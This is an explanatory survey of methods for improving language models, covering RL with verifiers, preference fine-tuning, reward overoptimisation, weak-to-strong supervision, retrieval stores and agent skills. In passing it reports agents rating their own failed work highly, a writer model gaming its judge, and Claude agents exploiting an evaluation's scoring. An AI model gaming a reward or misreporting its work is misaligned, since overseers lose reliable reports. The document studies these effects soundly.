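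Worked examples can also give a model its first correct answers. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) put two solved examples in front of half the training prompts and gradually reduced that share to zero. They tested this on Q, a programming language for financial databases that appears in little public code. Their 7B model, whose pre-training had included Q code, solved none of the test problems before this training. It solved 5.0% after GRPO alone and 26.3% after GRPO with the examples. Without the examples, the model learned to write valid Q but seldom solved the problem. The examples came from a bank of 50 verified programs, so this gain also relied on outside information.

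### Combining skills

Reinforcement learning can also help a model solve a hard problem by improving its accuracy on each step. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time and errors are independent, it solves a five-step problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. At 70% accuracy per step, that probability rises to 16.8%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this with four invented systems of calculation. In one, based on a three-rotor cipher machine, the model adds letters position by position, so ACZ plus BBC gives BDB. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models for 100 GRPO steps on single-operation problems, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations.

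Of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 tries, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% after training, averaging about 60%. The product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps correlated with its accuracy on the whole problem (correlations of 0.69 to 0.96). Training supplied no multi-step solutions, so these gains did not depend on a teacher demonstrating longer solutions. However, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had mastered, and such losses could lower pass@k at large k.

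A model can fail a problem in all 128 tries and still be able to solve it. If its success rate is 0.24%, it will fail all 128 tries 73% of the time, but it will fail 1,024 tries in a row only 8% of the time. The base model might therefore have solved some of the newly solved problems at the largest budget that Yue and colleagues used. Even so, a rise from below 1% to 60% is a large practical change, and it came from training on easier problems. The claim about realistic budgets describes many standard runs on small models fairly well, but the evidence does not support it as a general limit.

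Improving a model's individual steps does not help if the model cannot combine them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that could do each calculation separately improved on chains of three to five calculations through reinforcement learning only if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Single-step training was enough for the models that Wang and colleagues used, perhaps because those models had already been instruction-tuned and could presumably work through an expression one operation at a time.

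Once a model has some ability to combine steps, training can extend it. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4B model reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% after training on separate problems. A 30B model reached 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Their trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than those in training and used unfamiliar solution structures, though some lopsided structures remained difficult.

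Skills transfer less well when a problem combines them in an unfamiliar way. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models separately on each skill in a pair of mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed on problems that required both. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but that practicing the skills individually may not be enough for combined tasks. Some skills do transfer, since models can learn to apply a familiar way of combining steps to longer problems, but these experiments give little sign that models learn entirely new strategies.

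### The scale of the training runs

Most studies of RLVR use models with at most 32 billion parameters because the training takes a lot of compute. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* describes a small run that took 27 hours on eight processors, or 216 processor-hours. To partly reproduce the training of DAPO-Qwen-32B, Wen and colleagues used 32 processors for over two weeks, or more than 10,000 processor-hours.

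DeepSeek's published settings imply that R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training. Given the length limits, those answers contained at most 211 billion tokens, about 1.4% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pre-train its base model. Generating and learning from a token takes more computation than reading one in pre-training, so R1-Zero's training may have used more than 1.4% of the computing power used for pre-training. Even so, training could continue for much longer than it did in this early 2025 run.

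Results from small models may also understate what the method can do in larger ones. On AIME 2024, reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning took DeepSeek's 671B model to 77.9%, but its 32B model to only 47.0%. Wen and colleagues suggest that the smaller base model too often reached right answers through bad reasoning, or wrong answers through good reasoning, for the reward to be a useful guide. If they are right, how much RLVR can achieve depends heavily on the quality of the base model, even when the trained model can solve problems that the base model could not solve in a realistic number of tries.

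## Preference-based fine-tuning

No verifier can check whether an essay is moving or a summary is fair. Preference-based fine-tuning handles such tasks by taking its signal from a judge who compares answers. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the judges are people:

1. Developers fine-tune a pre-trained model on written examples of good answers.
2. The model writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and people mark the answer they prefer in each pair. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving every answer a score.
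3. Reinforcement learning raises the language model's average score, with a penalty for drifting from the model of step 1.

OpenAI used this method to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Labellers provided the training signal and also graded the final answers, so the comparison could not detect mistakes that labellers overlook.

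### From comparisons to a training objective

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in score into a chance of winning a comparison:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A lead of one point means winning 73% of comparisons, and a lead of two points 88%. To fit the scores, researchers minimise the average of

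−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the answer that the rater preferred and y_l the other one. Reinforcement learning then looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the starting model. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from settling on a single high-scoring answer. The ideal solution is the exponential reweighting that appeared in earlier sections:

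π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this equation around to express the score through the model:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it sums over every possible answer. But Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no separate reward model:

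−log σ( β · log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) )

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises this loss over the pairs. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, and gives most weight to pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. The original method uses a fixed set of pairs, while online DPO draws new pairs from the model as it trains.

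### What raters can pass on

Combining the formulas gives an exact version of the argument that human judgement limits this method. Suppose a share q of raters prefers y₁ to y₂, and the scores reproduce their choices perfectly. Then

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) · (q/(1 − q))^(1/β)

Suppose y₁ is a better answer than y₂ and β is 0.5. If 75% of raters prefer y₁, training multiplies its probability relative to y₂ by nine. If 51% prefer y₁, that ratio rises by only 8%. An even split changes nothing, and if 75% prefer y₂, training multiplies the probability of y₂ relative to y₁ by nine. A smaller β amplifies a faint preference, but it also amplifies errors, and distinguishing a true 51% preference from an even split takes around 10,000 comparisons.

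Preference-based fine-tuning can improve a model only until raters can no longer tell its better answers from its worse ones. This limit can be well above what the raters could write themselves, because comparing two answers is often easier than writing either one.

Many raters together can also be more reliable than any one of them. If each rater picks the better answer 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 101 raters picks it 98% of the time. A reward model fitted to many single judgements benefits in a similar way. However, if a shared misconception lowers each rater's accuracy to 45%, the majority is right only 16% of the time, and adding raters lowers that figure further.

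People can also judge outcomes they could not have planned. A weak chess player who would never find a winning combination can still see which side has been checkmated. Raters who wait for the outcome can therefore provide information they could not have provided by looking at the moves. This works only if raters can see the outcome, and see it soon enough for it to be used in training. A security hole in a program, for example, may go unnoticed for years.

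### Overoptimisation

A reward model only estimates what raters prefer, and training steers the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Overoptimisation means optimising a measured score so hard that true quality falls while the score still rises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this without paying for huge numbers of human ratings. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as true quality. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised a language model against these, and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the original.

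Distance from the starting model is d = √KL. For best-of-n sampling by the reward model's score, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. True quality followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method, and this β is unrelated to the penalty strength above. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so true quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gain is zero. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2, or about 150 samples, and returns to zero at d = 4, or about 24 million samples. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd.

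Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which moves the peak further out and makes it higher. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, so in this experiment the turning point depended on the reward model. Penalizing drift from the starting model worked much like stopping training early and did not raise the peak.

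Random noise in the reward model's scores means that part of each measured gain is luck. If noise and true quality vary equally and both follow a normal distribution, half of the gain is real. This noise slows progress but doesn't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

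Fresh comparisons on the model's new answers should reduce this second error. If researchers split the same distance into k stages and refit the reward model at each one, the curve for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of β · d · log k. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it cannot hold for an unlimited number of stages. Their experiment also leaves out raters' errors, because the stand-in for the raters is right by definition.

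DPO also suffers from overoptimization, even though it doesn't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used to describe overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods well, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences.

### How much more comparisons can buy

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified setting the gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K is at most

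σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the model can do no better than pick the best of those. The best of n draws from a normal distribution is only about σ√(2 log n) above the average. With p = 1 and a large enough K, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the bound from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The proof treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others. A real reward model can learn general rules and apply them to answers that nobody compared, so the bound does not directly apply to it.

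The growth rate held up in an experiment with real language models. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the rater and trained smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The best achievable gain rose in line with √(log M), with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, while a straight line in M explained only about half the variation. Plain log M fitted the smallest model about equally well. The growth pattern remained when they added random rater errors that changed about a third of the labels. This supports the claim that independent errors average out, but the experiment didn't test errors that raters share.

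### Replacing raters with a model

Human comparisons cost money, so developers often have a model compare answers instead. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write down principles and a model uses them to judge answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) notes that this method still begins with a phase of human feedback. According to the survey by Chen, Wang and Qu, later studies found that model judges agree with people about 80% of the time but favor longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own outputs.

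A self-rewarding language model both writes and judges answers. It writes several answers, scores them, and trains on the resulting pairs by DPO. The improved model then writes and judges the next batch, so in principle the training signal improves along with the answers. But the model may miss the same errors when judging that it makes when writing, and in earlier experiments with repeated self-judging, the gap closed within a few rounds.

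Tying rewards to a model's confidence makes the problem worse. Chen, Wang and Qu cite work by Tan and colleagues showing that this systematically over-rewards confident mistakes. The loop then reinforces the errors the model is most certain about. Agents that review their own work also overrate it. In *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (2026), such agents gave themselves mostly fours and fives out of five, even when the system had failed.

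One response is to train the judge too. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov tested trained judges on story writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026). Their reference judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on pairs of Reddit stories, agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used its verdicts to train smaller judges, some that reasoned before deciding and some that answered at once. Each judge then supplied the preferences for online DPO, and the reference judge rated the resulting stories.

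In one run, a 4-billion-parameter writing model trained by a reasoning judge of the same size rose to 803 Elo points and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the reference judge would prefer stories from the 803-point version about 85% of the time. A writing model trained by an untrained version of the judge finished slightly higher, at 542.

The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size, but training with the judges that answered immediately produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Training with an early version of one judge, which was 79.2% accurate, also gave better results than training with a later version of the same judge, which was 82.3% accurate. Accuracy on existing stories is evidently a poor predictor of how well a judge evaluates stories written to suit its preferences.

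The ranking of the two kinds of judge is less certain, because the reference judge also answered immediately and may share the preferences of the judges it favored. A different model preferred the stories by those judges' writers in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the highest-rated writer's stories began with the same line, which the reference judge apparently did not penalize but a human reading several of the stories probably would.

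Judge size had a clearer effect. With the writer fixed at 4 billion parameters, replacing a judge of the same size with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak score from 1,488 to 1,719 points (on a separate scale from the figures above). The judge again appears to account for part of the limit, though the same reference model defined quality throughout.

### Self-improvement reversal

Even a perfect judge doesn't keep repeated rounds going. Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, replaced the judge with an answer key, so every preference pair contained one right and one wrong answer. They first fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on given solutions. In each later round, the current model wrote 50 answers per question and trained on them by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the correct ones, by DPO on the pairs, or by alternating between the two. The best single-answer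 accuracy of Mistral-7B over five rounds was, in percent:

| | After first round | SFT | DPO | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 73.4 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 79.6 |
| GSM8K | 61.8 | 68.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| MATH | 13.9 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 17.6 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 35.2 | 35.8 | 37.0 | 36.4 |

Across models and tasks, accuracy levelled off or fell after four or five rounds. Wu and colleagues conclude that DPO and the alternating scheme work best when more than half of the first-round model's sampled answers are correct, and that SFT works best below that level. Mistral does not fit the conclusion about SFT. Its accuracy started well below half on MATH and MBPP, but the alternating scheme did best on MATH and DPO did best on MBPP, where SFT came last.

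Wu and colleagues then looked at the test problems that Mistral had failed after the first round and solved later. The first-round model could solve nearly all of them when given up to 64 tries, so many of these gains may have been modest shifts in probability. Both correct and incorrect answers became less varied over successive rounds.

They call the combination of rising accuracy and shrinking abilities "self-improvement reversal". It also appeared when models trained on GSM8K were tested on unfamiliar problems from the algebra part of MATH, which has five levels of difficulty. SFT and the alternating scheme lowered overall accuracy. DPO raised it, but the gain came from easy problems, and the gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened. Since the answer key had no systematic errors, rater ability cannot explain this plateau. The coverage limit fits better, as in the studies of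 RLVR with many tries.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

A more direct test of the ceiling argument is to train a capable model on the labels of a less capable one and see where it stops. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed this as a model of people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model on those labels. A second copy of the large model learned from true labels and served as the ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

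PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling model 90% and the student 75%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor would also score 60%, giving a PGR of zero.

Students trained on a weaker model's labels nearly always beat the supervisor that produced them. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. Adding a loss term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions raised the figure for the most unequal pairing from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap, but training a chain of increasingly large models worked better than going straight from the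 smallest to the largest. On predicting which answer people prefer, the task a reward model performs in RLHF, students recovered only about 10% of the gap and rarely more than 20%.

A student can outperform its labels because it already has much of the relevant knowledge and the supervisor's errors are hard for it to imitate. Larger students copied fewer of those errors. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) formalizes the first part of this explanation in a theoretical model where weak labels draw out features that the strong model acquired in pre-training. The gain is thus a form of elicitation, and the ceiling in the formula is the strong model's performance when trained on correct labels. With unlimited data, the student would eventually learn the errors too. In the preference task, students of much weaker supervisors began to get worse before completing one pass through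 the data.

Burns and colleagues also point out that their models' training data included a lot of text by people who could do these tasks well. Knowledge beyond the human level would not appear in such text and might be harder to draw out of a model.

Later results confirm the effect and show how fragile it is:

- On interactive tasks, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) reports students that consistently beat their weak supervisors and recovered up to 39.4% of the ceiling model's performance.
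- *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger gains when supervisor and student were closer in size.
- When the images to label differed from those the supervisor had trained on, students did worse than the supervisor in 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, according to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025).
- *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines cases where the student becomes confidently wrong in the supervisor's blind spots, which average accuracy can hide.

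The highest performance gap recovered (PGR) comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. Two people spent a week on methods for training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter one, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude agents then raised it to 0.97 in five days. But computing PGR requires true labels, and the agents had access to an evaluation server, so their search used information that a real weak supervisor wouldn't have. Anthropic also caught the agents exploiting the scoring in unexpected ways, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production.

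### Helping the judge

Other methods try to improve the judge's accuracy. A critique model can point out a single line of code for a rater to check, since nobody can read a million lines and decide whether they are safe. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge decides between them. Other proposals divide a problem into parts small enough for people to assess. All of these methods need tasks with the right structure, such as those whose flaws are easier to confirm than to find.

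Under the odds formula, if β = 0.5, a critique that raises the share of raters who prefer the better answer from 55% to 75% would increase the training effect from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 9. A persuasive critique of a correct answer would lower that share and weaken the effect.

The measured improvement in model judges depends heavily on the kind of help they get. Raychev and colleagues started with a 4-billion-parameter judge that agreed with their reference on 60.0% of story pairs. Fine-tuning it with STaR on its own successful reasoning raised agreement to only 60.7%, while training it to imitate the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model raised it to 64.7%. Reinforcement learning on the correctness of its verdicts reached 83.2%. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 verdicts added a little more.

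A separate judge can also help agents that rate themselves too generously. In *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows*, a judge built with weak-to-strong training gave more discriminating ratings than the agents gave themselves. With its feedback, the system repaired more failed solutions and spoiled fewer correct ones.

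## External knowledge bases and memory

The methods so far improve a model by changing its weights. An external knowledge base instead changes the text in the model's prompt. Its contents may come from outside, as with an archive of research papers, or from the system itself, as with notes on past attempts. Chen and colleagues point out in their survey that a knowledge base can keep growing after a task ends, whereas a revision to an answer is lost.

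### How retrieval works

Retrieval finds the parts of a collection that bear on a question. A typical system works like this:

1. The software splits every document into passages, often a few hundred words long.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, such that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software saves the vectors in an index.
3. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the software looks for the closest passages.
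4. The software puts the best few passages into the prompt, and the language model answers with them in view.

The usual measure of closeness between a question q and a passage p is cosine similarity, (q · p) / (|q| |p|). For a question with the vector (0.6, 0.8), a passage at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and one at (1, 0) scores 0.60, so the first passage ranks higher. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries.

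*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "harness" for the code around a model that builds its prompts, calls tools and keeps track of its state. Retrieval is one of the harness's jobs.

### Why facts need an outside source

By the data-processing inequality, a model can't recover a fact that left no trace in its weights, however long it reasons. For *The Future of Facts*, Davidson and colleagues asked commercial models for stock index values, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When they raised the reasoning effort from low to medium, GPT 5.4's average recall stayed at 45% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's went from 65% to 64%.

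Self-checking also fails if the model has seen too little about a fact. In the controlled part of the study, the researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and wrote ten differently worded sentences about each. They fine-tuned models on these sentences alone, then asked them either to give the answer or to say whether a proposed answer was correct. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it, but with too little exposure they could do neither. The smallest GPT 5.4 model recalled almost none of the real facts and judged proposed answers correctly only 39% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

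A model that doesn't know an answer usually can't recognise it either, unless it has partly learned the fact. Davidson and colleagues suggest that there was no gap between producing and recognising answers on Natural Questions because the models had fully learned the facts. That may explain the questions they got right, but even the best model missed more than half, and it had probably seen too little training data on many of those.

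Recognition is also of little use without a short list of candidates, which retrieval can supply. GPT 5.4 accepted 12% of the altered scores for basketball games from around 2013, so if it checked 500 plausible scores for one game, it would accept about 60 wrong ones. If it checked just two scores, one correct and one altered, it would accept only the correct one about 70% of the time.

### What limits a store

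Suppose the store contains the answer to a share c of all questions, the search finds it with probability r, and the model answers correctly with probability a when the right passage is in its prompt. On all other questions the model relies on its own knowledge and has accuracy u. Then

accuracy = c · r · a + (1 − c · r) · u

With c = 0.9, r = 0.8, a = 0.9 and u = 0.3, retrieval and use contribute 64.8% and unaided knowledge 8.4%, totaling 73.2%. Perfect use of the passages would raise the total to 80.4%, perfect search to 84%, and both together to 93%. The remaining 7 percentage points could come only from a fuller store or a more knowledgeable model.

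Subtracting u gives the gain from having the store:

gain = c · r · (a − u)

The gain is negative if the model does worse with the passage than without it, and small if the model can already answer most of the questions without it. The formula assumes that a failed search does not lower accuracy. If irrelevant passages cut accuracy from the unaided 30% to 10%, the total in the example drops to 67.6%.

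False entries lower a, because the model may believe them. This matters most when the system writes the store itself.

### Stores that a system writes itself

An early example is Voyager (2023), an agent that played Minecraft. It saved working programs as reusable skills and looked them up for later tasks. Newer systems also store advice. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a model judges whether each attempt at a task succeeded, without seeing the correct result. The agent then writes notes, drawing strategies from successes and warnings from failures. Each note has a title, a one-sentence description and a lesson, and the software retrieves the relevant notes for later tasks.

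On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the notes raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a benchmark of real software bugs, the two Gemini models gained 4.6 and 3.4 points. Adding notes on failures to notes on successes raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on the shopping sites from 46.5% to 49.7%.

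The judge was right about 72.7% of the shopping attempts. When the researchers simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, the results hardly changed. Judging errors may matter more on harder tasks. If the judge errs equally often in both directions and half of all attempts succeed, 27% of the attempts it labels successful are really failures. If only a tenth succeed, that share rises to 77%. On hard tasks, where the agent most needs help, the store would then fill with strategies that don't work.

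According to the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), checking entries before saving them usually produces a better-performing library than accepting whatever the agent proposes, although stricter checks are not always better.

### Skills written by people and by models

In current agents, a skill is a folder of written instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts and reference files. The agent at first sees only the names and descriptions of its skills, then opens those that look useful. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) tested whether skills help on 84 professional tasks, each with a mechanical check of the result. Its rules barred skills from containing a task's solution.

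Across seven combinations of model and agent software, human-written skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 points, to 40.6%. The researchers also asked five of these agents to write down useful procedures before starting. This brought no measurable gain, and the average pass rate was 1.3 points lower than with no skills. The procedures were often too vague to help.

This is to be expected when the model fills the store before it has tried anything, because the text contains only what the model already knew. A human-written skill can add information the model lacks. For a task about flood risk, one named the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses, and the average pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%.

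A later version of the benchmark has 87 tasks and 18 combinations, and human-written skills raised the pass rate by 16.6 points. It also changes the test of self-written skills so that one session writes them and a fresh session gets them along with the task. On the three combinations tested, the pass rate fell 8.1 to 11.5 points below that of agents with no skills. Bad advice was only part of the reason. In ten of twelve runs the researchers examined from two of the agents, the second session never looked at the skills. In a run with the third agent, writing the skill used up the time for the task. One skill did include an instruction to assume that a scan was in millimetres, which put the answer off by a factor of 1,000, but the benchmark's maintainers later changed the check to accept answers based on that assumption.

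In *FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment tasks, agents loaded self-written skills in 97.7% of episodes (excluding one model), but the skills rarely made them more accurate.

Good skills help less when the agent has to choose them. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports a pass rate of 55.4% for Claude when it had to load the human-written skills and 51.2% when it could decide for itself. In the later SkillsBench results, tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, compared with 19.0 for tasks with two or three. Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, in some cases by steering the agent away from a simpler method that worked.

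The gain also depends on the model. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) concludes that skills mainly help the strongest models and do little for weaker ones. On SkillsBench, however, the mid-ranking model gained the most. With the same agent software, GLM 5.1 gained 25.7 points, compared with 15.8 for the strongest model, GPT-5.5, and 4.1 for the weakest, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. This pattern fits the gain formula, because a weak model may use a skill badly (low a) and a strong one needs it less (high u).

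### Closing the difference with feedback

Model-written skills improve a great deal once the model can revise them after seeing how they perform. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolve Where It Matters*, introduced SkillPlumber, which labels each instruction in a skill after a failed run as followed, ignored or never relevant. An ignored instruction may only need clearer wording, while one that the agent followed may be wrong. The agent's own model then rewrites the skill, up to five times, and stops when the task's verifier accepts the result. The number of tasks solved, out of 207 from three benchmarks, was:

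| | No skill | First self-written skill | Revised with SkillRevise, an earlier method | Revised with SkillPlumber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88 | 90 | 124 | 143 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85 | 90 | 128 | 146 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73 | 71 | 105 | 134 |

The first draft again helped very little. Some of the later gain must come from extra tries, since an agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five runs. But SkillRevise also had five rounds, so extra tries cannot easily explain SkillPlumber's lead over it. The bigger limitation is that the method revises and tests each skill on the same task, so the counts don't measure how well the skills would work on similar tasks.

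Two other projects report model-written skills that beat human-written ones on SkillsBench:

- Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvoSkills*, had one session write the skill and a separate one write tests for it. When the skill passed those tests, the benchmark's hidden tests returned a single pass or fail, up to five times per task. The pass rate reached 71.1%, which is 40.5 points above the result without skills. The finished skills also raised the pass rates of six other models by about 35 to 44 points. They may partly contain solutions to these particular tasks, which the benchmark's rules forbid in human-written skills.
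- Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, reached 60.7% with GPT-6 Luna, compared with 56.4% for human-written skills and 54.5% for SkillEvolver, an earlier method that revises skills by a fixed procedure. Their agent follows written instructions for improving skills, and it also used the procedure to improve those instructions. Without that second step, the result was 55.9%.

By contrast, the refinement method in *SkillAxe* (2026) raised the average score only from 24.9% to 27.3%, closing 11.4% of the gap with human-written skills. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) also found that self-created skills helped, but less than human-written ones.

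The clearest gains all rely on feedback from running the task, so the new information comes from the verifier and the environment. The test conditions were also favorable. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) notes that nearly all evidence on skills comes from agents that start with no memory and get a skill hand-picked for the task, whereas agents in ordinary use choose from whatever skills are installed.

### Moving stored experience into the weights

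Training a model on the contents of a store would remove the need to search it. In the formula, this raises u instead of r. One way to train the model is self-distillation, with the notes in the teacher's prompt. SDPO, which puts past solutions and error messages there, made models much better at the programming problems they had practised on, but not at new ones.

Facts are hard to maintain in the weights. Davidson and colleagues taught models invented facts, then trained the models further on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. Recall of the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and then levelled off. In another experiment, the researchers trained the models on a new answer to an old question. The models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct when asked about it, since nothing in the training data had marked it as out of date.

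Commercial models show some signs of the same problem. When asked which song held a given place in the US charts in a given week, they were more likely to accept a wrong song if it had held that place in an adjacent week than if it was a random song from the top ten.

A store avoids this because its owner can delete the old entry. People can also read a store and move it to another model. CoEvoSkills, for example, shared skills between models. Training makes the most sense for skills and facts that a system needs constantly and that rarely change.

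### What a store can add beyond human knowledge

A store can hold more than one person could learn. In 2026, Li and colleagues counted about two million publicly available skills, including some duplicates. If each were of median length, reading them all without a break would take over a decade. But people wrote a working solution for every task in SkillsBench, so even a system that beats human-written skills on that benchmark has not gone beyond what people can do.

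A stronger case is literature-based discovery, which combines published findings into a conclusion that nobody has stated. The information scientist Don Swanson gave the classic example in 1986. Some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others that blood is often unusually viscous in people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold cuts off circulation to the fingers. Swanson noticed that the two groups of papers rarely cited each other, and proposed fish oil as a treatment. In 1989, a small controlled trial found that it helped patients with the primary form of the syndrome tolerate cold.

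Swanson made the connection by searching and reading, long before language models, so the case supports the principle but is little evidence of how well a model would do. A model could compare far more papers, but the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of papers. A store of 10,000 findings contains about 50 million pairs. Suppose 50 of these pairs point to something true and new, and a judge accepts 90% of them along with 1% of the others. The system would then propose about 500,000 connections, of which 45, or one in 11,000, would be real. About half of its proposals would be real only if the judge wrongly accepted no more than about one pair in a million.

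## Self-play

In self-play, a system practises with a copy of itself. This gives it a steady stream of problems at the right level of difficulty, which a knowledge base doesn't provide. The approach produced programs that play board games far better than any person, and researchers have since tried to apply it to language models.

### Self-play in board games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go from the rules alone. Its neural network takes a board position s and gives a probability P(s, a) for each legal move a, along with a prediction v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats these steps:

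1. Before each move, a tree search explores 1,600 continuations. At every position on the way it follows the move with the highest value of Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)). Here Q is the average predicted result of the continuations that began with that move, N counts visits to the position and the move, and c is a constant.
2. The program chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one.
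3. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is +1 or −1.
4. Training makes the network predict both the result and the search's choices. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, it minimises (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log P(s, a), where π(a) is the share of visits that went to move a.

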